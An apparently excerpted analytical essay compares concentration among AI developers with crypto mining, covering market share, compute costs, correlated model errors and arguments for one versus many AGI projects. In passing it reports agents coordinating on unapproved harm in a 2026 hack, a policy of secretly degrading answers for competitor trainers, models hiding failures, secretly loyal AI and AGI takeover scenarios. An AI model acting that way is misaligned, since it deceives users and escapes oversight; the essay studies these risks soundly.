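Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies and got a very different result. OpenAI had 56% of spending, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The officers expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, which would mean an HHI of at least 3,457.

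Each firm had invested in the company that its survey ranked first. That may reflect bias, but the two firms also surveyed different groups. Menlo's sample included start-ups that build AI products, and its respondents favoured Anthropic most strongly for writing code. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large companies, many of which had adopted OpenAI's products early for chatbots and internal search.

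Revenue is a more neutral check on Menlo's figures. Epoch found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since passing an annual rate of $1 billion, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and that it could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026 if both trends held. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing later showed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), more than the $16.3 billion for the whole first half (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*). Without an equally recent figure for OpenAI, it is unclear whether Anthropic has overtaken it. But Anthropic's growth makes the direction of Menlo's figures believable, if not the exact shares.

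OpenAI seems to have lost share among business customers in much the way Lido lost share of staked ether. OpenAI kept growing, but much of the new business went to other suppliers. Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Meanwhile, the market more than doubled in about six months, to $8.4 billion a year.

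All this happened without anything like crypto's campaigns. Nobody had to get a promise from OpenAI or shame its customers into leaving, because competitors offered models that many customers preferred. Over much of the same period, ownership of computing power became more concentrated. Competition among developers did not stop this and may have contributed to it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power mostly from the big cloud companies.

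### Who controls what the systems do

Nobody seems to have measured concentration at the last layer. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argues that control is widely spread even though development is concentrated, because millions of users choose the tasks and some adapt the models with further training. If that is right, it would be hard for all the world's AI systems to serve a single goal.

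A commenter objected that the layers form a chain, since whoever has the hardware and software can cut the users off. The author compared AI developers to Amazon, which could in principle seize the servers it rents out but needs its customers' money and is bound by contracts. The author conceded that a government might hold the real control, since it could nationalise the industry.

AI users are in some ways in a weaker position than the members of a mining pool, since they own neither the machines nor the models. Their main protection, like the miners', is that they can go elsewhere, and this depends on how many developers remain. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of the officers were using or testing models from at least three developers.

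### The cost of staying in the race

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Twelve gigawatts, for example, would cost about $456 billion at that price. OpenAI can rent data centres instead of buying them, but then their owners need the money, and Epoch expected the five big cloud companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations by late 2026.

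According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power as of its amended filing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Few companies could find suppliers willing to sign such contracts. This resembles Arnosti and Weinberg's model of crypto mining, in which small cost advantages and economies of scale leave room for only a few participants.

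But a developer can stay close behind for much less. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet one of the six makes the open-weight model that trails the leaders by six or seven months. High costs may therefore limit how many companies can lead more than how many can stay close behind.

### Renting from competitors

Anthropic depends on companies that compete with it. According to Parekh, Anthropic's draft filing listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business and at least $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. More than a third of a possible $750 billion in total commitments would pay for Google's cloud or chips that Google designed.

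Anthropic also rents data centres from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, another of the five large developers. Either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027, according to the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At full delivery they would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or nearly as much per quarter as Anthropic spent on all its computing power in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX ended them, Anthropic would have three months to replace that capacity in a tight market.

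SpaceX would also suffer, since its AI business had just produced its first profit as a public company. Anthropic has also spread its contracts over several suppliers, as client-diversity campaigners would advise. The danger is greatest if a supplier comes to value winning the AI race more than the rent.

### A lead that feeds on itself

An AI developer can use its best model to build the next one. If the leader's model is better at research than its rivals' models, the lead could widen without any further advantage in money or staff. Mining pools don't have this advantage, because being large doesn't make a pool better at mining.

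Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigate how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that METR concluded AI was probably the main reason progress was still running at that pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

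For overall AI progress to have doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Cotra reasons that if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelve.

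Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival and works twice as fast. In a year it makes two years' worth of progress at the rival's speed, so its lead grows from six months to eighteen. That would be a large step towards dominance, but it happens only if the rival doesn't speed up too.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in a *Shortform* thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. That put OpenAI in front for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, which let it catch up and then take the lead. On this reading, Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training later, and AI assistance would explain less of its speed-up.

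*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting that brings AI's share below half. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. Ten times the labour alone would then speed up progress about 3.5 times, while ten times as much of both would speed it up tenfold. If so, a developer's lead depends heavily on chips, which rivals can buy and governments can restrict.

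Outsiders will find this hard to settle because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it also means that a leading developer is likely to keep the best evidence of its growing lead private.

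OpenAI was more open about one measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows from the results for 13 models that loss had fallen 7.1 times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of training breakthroughs as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

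The break in February may have a more ordinary cause. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed improvements arrived together. Loss also leaves out the effects of later stages of training. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. On 5 December METR's researchers discussed why two broader capability measures show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

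For pluralism, the gap between developers matters more than how fast any one of them moves. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to have accelerated in the past year, which would keep them close to each other but leave slower developers further behind. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If other developers published theirs, outsiders could at least see whether one company was steadily pulling ahead, although scores from different companies are hard to compare directly.

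### Governments

A government can remove a developer from the market faster than any competitor can. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

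The Pentagon has separately designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

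Neither action has pushed Anthropic out of the lead so far. It earned more in the three months after its models returned than in the six months before, although its growth slowed. A longer withdrawal could have done much more damage, particularly to a company with such large computing bills.

According to MUFG, the United States has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing power, and all five developers in Epoch's estimates are American. They compete with one another, but the same government can order any of them to stop selling a model. A blockchain would be similarly concentrated if its largest pools looked independent but all needed the same landlord's permission to switch on their machines.

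## Whether models from different companies fail together

All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates answer to the same government. Their models could still protect users from one another's mistakes, as independent clients usually do on Ethereum (the Holesky failure was an exception), but AI models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. It is much less clear how much of this is due to similarities between the models and how much is due to some questions being hard for any model.

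### Measuring shared mistakes

Researchers measure correlated errors by giving several models the same questions and marking each answer right or wrong. If two models err independently, the correlation between their errors is 0. If they fail on exactly the same questions, it is 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

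p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 4.6% if the correlation were 0.4. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so a user who compares them won't notice the error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) suggests treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign.

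For larger groups, researchers calculate the effective number of independent models. Averaging the verdicts of N independent models cuts the random variation in the result to 1/N of a single model's. If their errors have an average correlation of r, the variation falls only to (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The group is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent models. Ten models with an error correlation of 0.396 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.396), or about 2.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.5 in this case.

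The formula describes how much information a group's average contains. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also doesn't determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as independent models would be. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

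Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only a little over 2%. The effective number can therefore make a group look safer than it is.

### The same wrong answers

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measures how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures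 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. This makes sense, since a company often reuses training data, methods and even an earlier model. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Larger models also tended to agree more.

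Better models may be converging in how they work. They may also have stopped making careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer stood out because they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. This resembles the matching block templates that revealed Bitcoin's proxy pools.

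When models share errors, the same person can be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is due to error.

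### How much variety another company adds

Using different models helps more than using copies of one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Errors in separate runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.679, compared with 0.396 for different models. Ten copies would therefore be equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and ten different models to about 2.2.

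Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. The market was right 66 to 70% of the time, whether it had five traders or forty. A copy working alone was right 70% of the time.

Choosing the second model from another company seems to add less. Among 15 models, Chen found an error correlation of 0.528 within model families and 0.459 across them. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40) and leading models from different companies (0.42). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, also found no clear difference between families.

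The newest models in these studies shared many of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), an older forecasting test, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.742 to 0.822.

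The studies used different tasks, so the rows in this table are only loosely comparable.

| Group | Average correlation | Worth in independent models | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 30 small models making estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
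| 3 leading models as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 older models as forecasters (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A group of models whose errors are more independent can still be less accurate if some of the models are weak. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent models, and that adding five weaker open-weight models doubled this to 3.8. But the majority vote of the larger group was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time.

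Gorbett and colleagues found a similar problem when they paired models from different families. They trained simple detectors to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Cross-family pairs had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of detector it rose slightly. This is because the formula for joint failure also includes the models' error rates, which varied a lot from pair to pair.

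Company names may be a poor guide to which models will fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide by studying 38 models from 20 providers. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare each pair of models, because replies with a similar structure compress better together than apart. They then removed the part of this effect that came only from the replies' length and mix of characters.

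Models whose replies differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The link held after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning, but it was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was taken into account, so two chatbots can evidently say quite different things and still fail on the same questions. When Tieman and Markou used structure to choose groups of five models, a majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

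### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models can share many errors without having any flaw in common. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard, and each model gets 55% of them wrong. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall. Even if the models err independently on every question, both will be wrong on about 15% of questions, more than the 9% expected from multiplying 30% by 30%, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.3.

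In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any finding of monoculture depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. They reanalysed answers from HELM and Hugging Face using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. With this method, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

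The result also depends on which models are analysed. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked independent. Adding other companies' models revealed errors that OpenAI's models shared. The method judges a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so if every model had the same blind spot, it would just classify those questions as hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement.

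Jo and colleagues still concluded that the Hugging Face models showed some real monoculture. Those models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at. For Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure comes from Helm, so it is weak evidence that models share flaws.

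Spiro's high correlations are even weaker evidence. Spiro defined an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcomes, which can make their errors correlate even when their guesses don't. For example, two forecasters who know nothing about a series of even-chance events might each guess 50%, plus or minus a random amount that is typically 20 percentage points. Their guesses would be unrelated, yet their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any in the study. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research. People answering the same 568 questions might also have shown high correlations.

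Comparisons between pairs of models that answered the same questions are more reliable. Hard questions could account for much of the 0.396 correlation that Begin and colleagues found between different models, and so for the estimate that ten different models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. But hard questions can't easily explain why the correlation was higher, at 0.679, between copies of the same model on the same test. Tieman and Markou's result also comes from this kind of comparison.

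Another way to meet the objection is to measure difficulty without using the models being tested. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 questions, each answered by 100 people, about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families had an error correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.2 independent models. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation.

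A question can be hard for AI models without being hard for people. Kohli also counted the most common human answer as correct, so models that interpret the instructions differently from most people would be marked wrong together. This may have happened, since about half of the errors in cases where all nine models failed came from answering "contradiction" too readily.

Hossain and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how weaker models did on it. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47 in their main test and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 in a second one. But the questions that a model with 92% accuracy gets wrong may not be the ones that a model with 66% accuracy gets wrong, so this adjustment could miss much of what makes questions hard for the leading models.

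Mistakes in the answer key could also look like shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of two-choice questions, and two models err independently on about 4%. Each model will appear to be right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of more than 0.4, not far below the 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Grok. Nine or ten wrong answers in the key would also explain why Chen's 67 models all failed together more often than predicted.

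Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They tested claims in opposite pairs, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about one of them. In some tests, this showed that at least 11% of the claims both models accepted were false, although the true figure was as high as 37%. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent.

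The reason two models are both wrong makes no difference to someone relying on one to catch the other's errors, but it matters when deciding what to do about them. A developer with different data or methods might avoid a flaw the models share, while another developer at the same level won't help if the questions are beyond current AI.

### Why models might share flaws

Training data is the most obvious reason models from different companies might fail together, since every large developer uses text from the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The models erred in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts, which the study attributes to the web text they share. That is plausible, but the four companies also use similar methods, so the comparison can't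 isolate the effect of data.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in theory how models trained on the same data can all fail together, however many developers there are. Suppose one example in 1,000 is of some rare type, and all developers train on the same 3,000 examples. There is a 5% chance that the data contain no example of that type, and then every model may get that type wrong. If two developers each collected their own 3,000 examples, the chance that both sets would lack the type would be only 0.25%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more independent data can solve this problem. When failures come from chance events during training instead, training again on the same data can help.

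Developers can also train a model on the answers of another company's model, a practice called distillation. This could pass on the other model's mistakes along with its skills. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation is one reason their 38 models were so alike, but they did not test this. Outsiders would find it hard to test because companies rarely disclose what they trained on.

The third possible cause is training on feedback, in which a model learns to give the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, before and after one such method. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. This shows that feedback makes one model's answers more consistent from run to run, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike.

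Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing whether feedback training makes models from different developers fail together. They gave this training to three such models, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was very brief, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect in commercial models. So far, there is little evidence that feedback causes agreement between companies' models.

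All these causes depend on how developers make their models, not on who owns them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that a single system can combine many separate algorithms. In its simulations of hiring, such a system did slightly better than a separate algorithm for each firm, and both did better than one ordinary algorithm used by every firm. By the same logic, one AI company could train several very different models, while ten companies with similar data and methods might produce models that fail together.

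### Wrong answers and dangerous behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, and we can learn little about a model's goals from those. Two models trained on the same websites might have the same gaps in their knowledge, yet behave differently when they have a chance to cheat because their developers trained them to follow different rules. Conversely, models that share few factual errors might all learn to hide their failures if similar training rewarded them for it.

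Hossain and colleagues' second test is a little more relevant to safety. It used 300 pairs of answers from a dataset made for safety training, and the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok had a correlation of 0.60. If that holds more widely, a company that checks its model with a competitor's may miss many of the problems its own model misses. However, the three models matched the reference judgment only 71% of the time on average, so part of the correlation may come from a shared disagreement with the reference about which answer is better. The test also measured whether models recognise bad answers, not whether they behave badly themselves.

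In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, according to Tieman and Markou, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Tieman and Markou use the hack to illustrate how near-identical agents can fail together, so it shows the risk of running many copies of similar models but not whether a competitor's model would have joined in. To find that out, researchers would have to give models from several companies the same opportunity to do harm and count how often all of them took it. Tieman and Markou tested only answers to questions and left the behaviour of agents to future work.

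## The case for many AI developers and the case for few

Hardly any Bitcoin or Ethereum users wanted a single party in charge, though they argued about how to prevent it and about who counted as one party. People who work on AI disagree about whether having many developers is the right goal. Some think a dominant developer would endanger everyone else, while others think each additional developer raises the chance of disaster.

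### Protection from whoever comes first

Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If its AGI sped up AI research enough, the project might automate most of the economy, raise an army or disarm other countries before anyone could stop it. If a company's chief executive controlled the AGI, that person could become a dictator.

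Several developers of similar strength would make this much harder. The danger may also be smaller than it sounds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would let anyone dominate the losers completely.

In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Buterin argues more broadly that businesses, governments and crowds are all useful but become dangerous if they grow too strong. He wants ideas and technology to spread more widely so that none of the three grows too strong, but accepts that people will also need better ways to defend themselves against whatever spreads.

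In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, applies the principle even to an AI with good values: "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." Barak credits America's success to checks and balances rather than saintly presidents. In reply to people who would centralize AI for safety, Barak argues that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were real but the loss of freedom was not worth it.

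Another argument is that outsiders catch mistakes. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski points out that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge accepted practice. Konwinski also criticises an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

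Barak and Konwinski both rely on examples in which society survived its mistakes and learned from them. Their arguments are weaker when applied to an accident that nobody could undo.

### Racing, theft and oversight

The main argument for having few developers is that competition makes them careless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of this by Armstrong and colleagues. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest c − s wins. Another number, e, measures how much developers hate losing. When e is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for them as a disaster.

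Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and both know it. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, and will prefer this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is lower. If e is 1 and capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n developers is 1/(n + 1). Average safety is then one third with two developers and one sixth with five. These levels are not forecasts, but they expose a problem for pluralism: a close balance between developers is exactly what makes this race dangerous.

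Competition can also reward safety. Companies may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Some evidence suggests, however, that customers don't always choose the safer product. In an online discussion of whether to centralize AGI development, one participant pointed out that people had switched to models that blatantly lied because those models were more capable.

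Security may be easier with fewer developers, too. Aaron Scher, a critic of decentralized AGI development, imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing a central project's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If three projects each had a 33% chance of being robbed, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. Three projects would be as safe as the central one only if each had about a 21% chance of being robbed. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and a government could help several companies protect themselves.

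*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) mentions the related argument that a small number of developers are easier to monitor. They would probably also be easier to stop in an emergency. However, a single project would leave fewer outside experts who could recognise misconduct.

### One project for the West, or for a coalition

Hadshar and Davidson weighed most of these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded that centralization was "probably net bad" but that nobody should be confident either way.

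A single project would end racing between Western companies, but regulation might prevent much of that racing anyway. China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. Pooling American chips could lengthen the US lead and allow a pause at a critical moment, but bureaucracy could waste the advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the US and China could lead to war as well as loss of control over AI, so reducing racing at home could do more harm than good if it made the international race worse.

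Hadshar and Davidson were more confident about the drawbacks of a single project. It would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the government. A few insiders could more easily train its AI to be secretly loyal to them. Its founders could set up checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan to stop the project from ignoring those checks once it was powerful.

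Their conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people do. A commenter objected that which humans hold power matters only if humans stay in control. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely might therefore accept a dangerous concentration of power, but only if centralization would prevent that loss.

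Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a temporary monopoly run by a coalition of democracies. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Members would ban training leading models outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and every founding country would have access to kill switches. The monopoly is meant to prevent a race, and the involvement of other governments is meant to keep it from leading to a dictatorship.

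They might not prevent it. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone, so the project's Nakamoto coefficient would be 1 at a threshold of one half. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding countries. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same note, mentions only the vote requirement. It also lets companies buy up to 23% of the shares, without voting rights. If companies bought all 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone too.

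The note's author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because they now think AI is less likely to dramatically speed up its own development and are more hopeful that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Forethought does not currently plan to pursue most of this research further, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

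### One careful developer or one careless one

Scher compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. More developers means more draws, and a single dangerous AI could ruin everything. A co-author of the single-project analysis replied that one good developer might save everybody.

A simple calculation, made here for illustration, shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose each of n developers independently has a chance p of building a dangerous AI. If some AIs are dangerous and others are safe, let d be the chance that the safe ones can stop the dangerous ones. The chance of disaster is

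pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ) × (1 − d).

The first term covers the case in which every AI is dangerous, and the second covers the case in which only some are. The table uses p = 5%.

| Chance that safe AIs stop dangerous ones | Risk with one developer | Two developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9.8% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
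| 100% | 5% | 0.25% | practically zero |

A second developer lowers the risk if d is above one half, whatever p is. Six developers are safer than one only if d is above about 81%, and even when d is 95% they are more dangerous than two. The author who defended the good developer later reached a similar view informally, that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

A second developer is less valuable if developers tend to fail together or race each other. Their models often fail together on test questions, and if the developers do too, there are fewer cases in which one can rescue the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two failures and d at 80%, two developers would have a risk of 3.6% instead of 2.2%. Racing could raise the risk more. If competition doubled each developer's risk to 10%, the total for two independent developers would be 4.6%, almost as high as the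 5% for one developer without a race.

Nobody knows what d is, and it probably differs between kinds of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a tool for finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. In nuclear strategy, some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome.

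Scher is pessimistic because defenders would have to survive every lethal technology that AI helped to invent, perhaps a century's worth within five years. If there were ten such technologies and defenders had a 95% chance of surviving each, they would have only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten.

But a careful developer can help before there is anything to fight. It could share a method for making AI safe, prove that standard training produces dangerous AI, or show that safe development can be profitable. Any of these could lower the other developers' p. Scher gave the first a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk if it happened, the second 30% and the third 20%, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

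The opposing view was that good developers would matter more for the next few years, but bad ones might matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the best number of developers could fall as AI improves. It might also make sense to allow many developers of ordinary AI but strictly limit who can build the most dangerous systems.

### Between one and many

Hadshar and Davidson suggested two compromises. In one, several companies would continue to compete, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Scher considered rules that strict to be centralization under another name. Hadshar and Davidson used "centralization" only for a single project that does all the basic training, because that is what would concentrate power. The two arrangements do differ, because the power to forbid a model does not give a regulator one of its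 own. But a regulator that could approve only its favourites would have much of the power that a single project would have.

In the other compromise, one project would do only the basic training and safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that adapt and sell them. Customers could choose among sellers, but those sellers would all depend on one supplier, much as Ethereum's validators depend on a few builders. The project might still be able to weaken the models it shared.

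*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead proposes ways to make a central project safer from within. It recommends that the project separate the people who measure the risk of catastrophe from those who manage it, and prepare for an attempted power grab by its own members.

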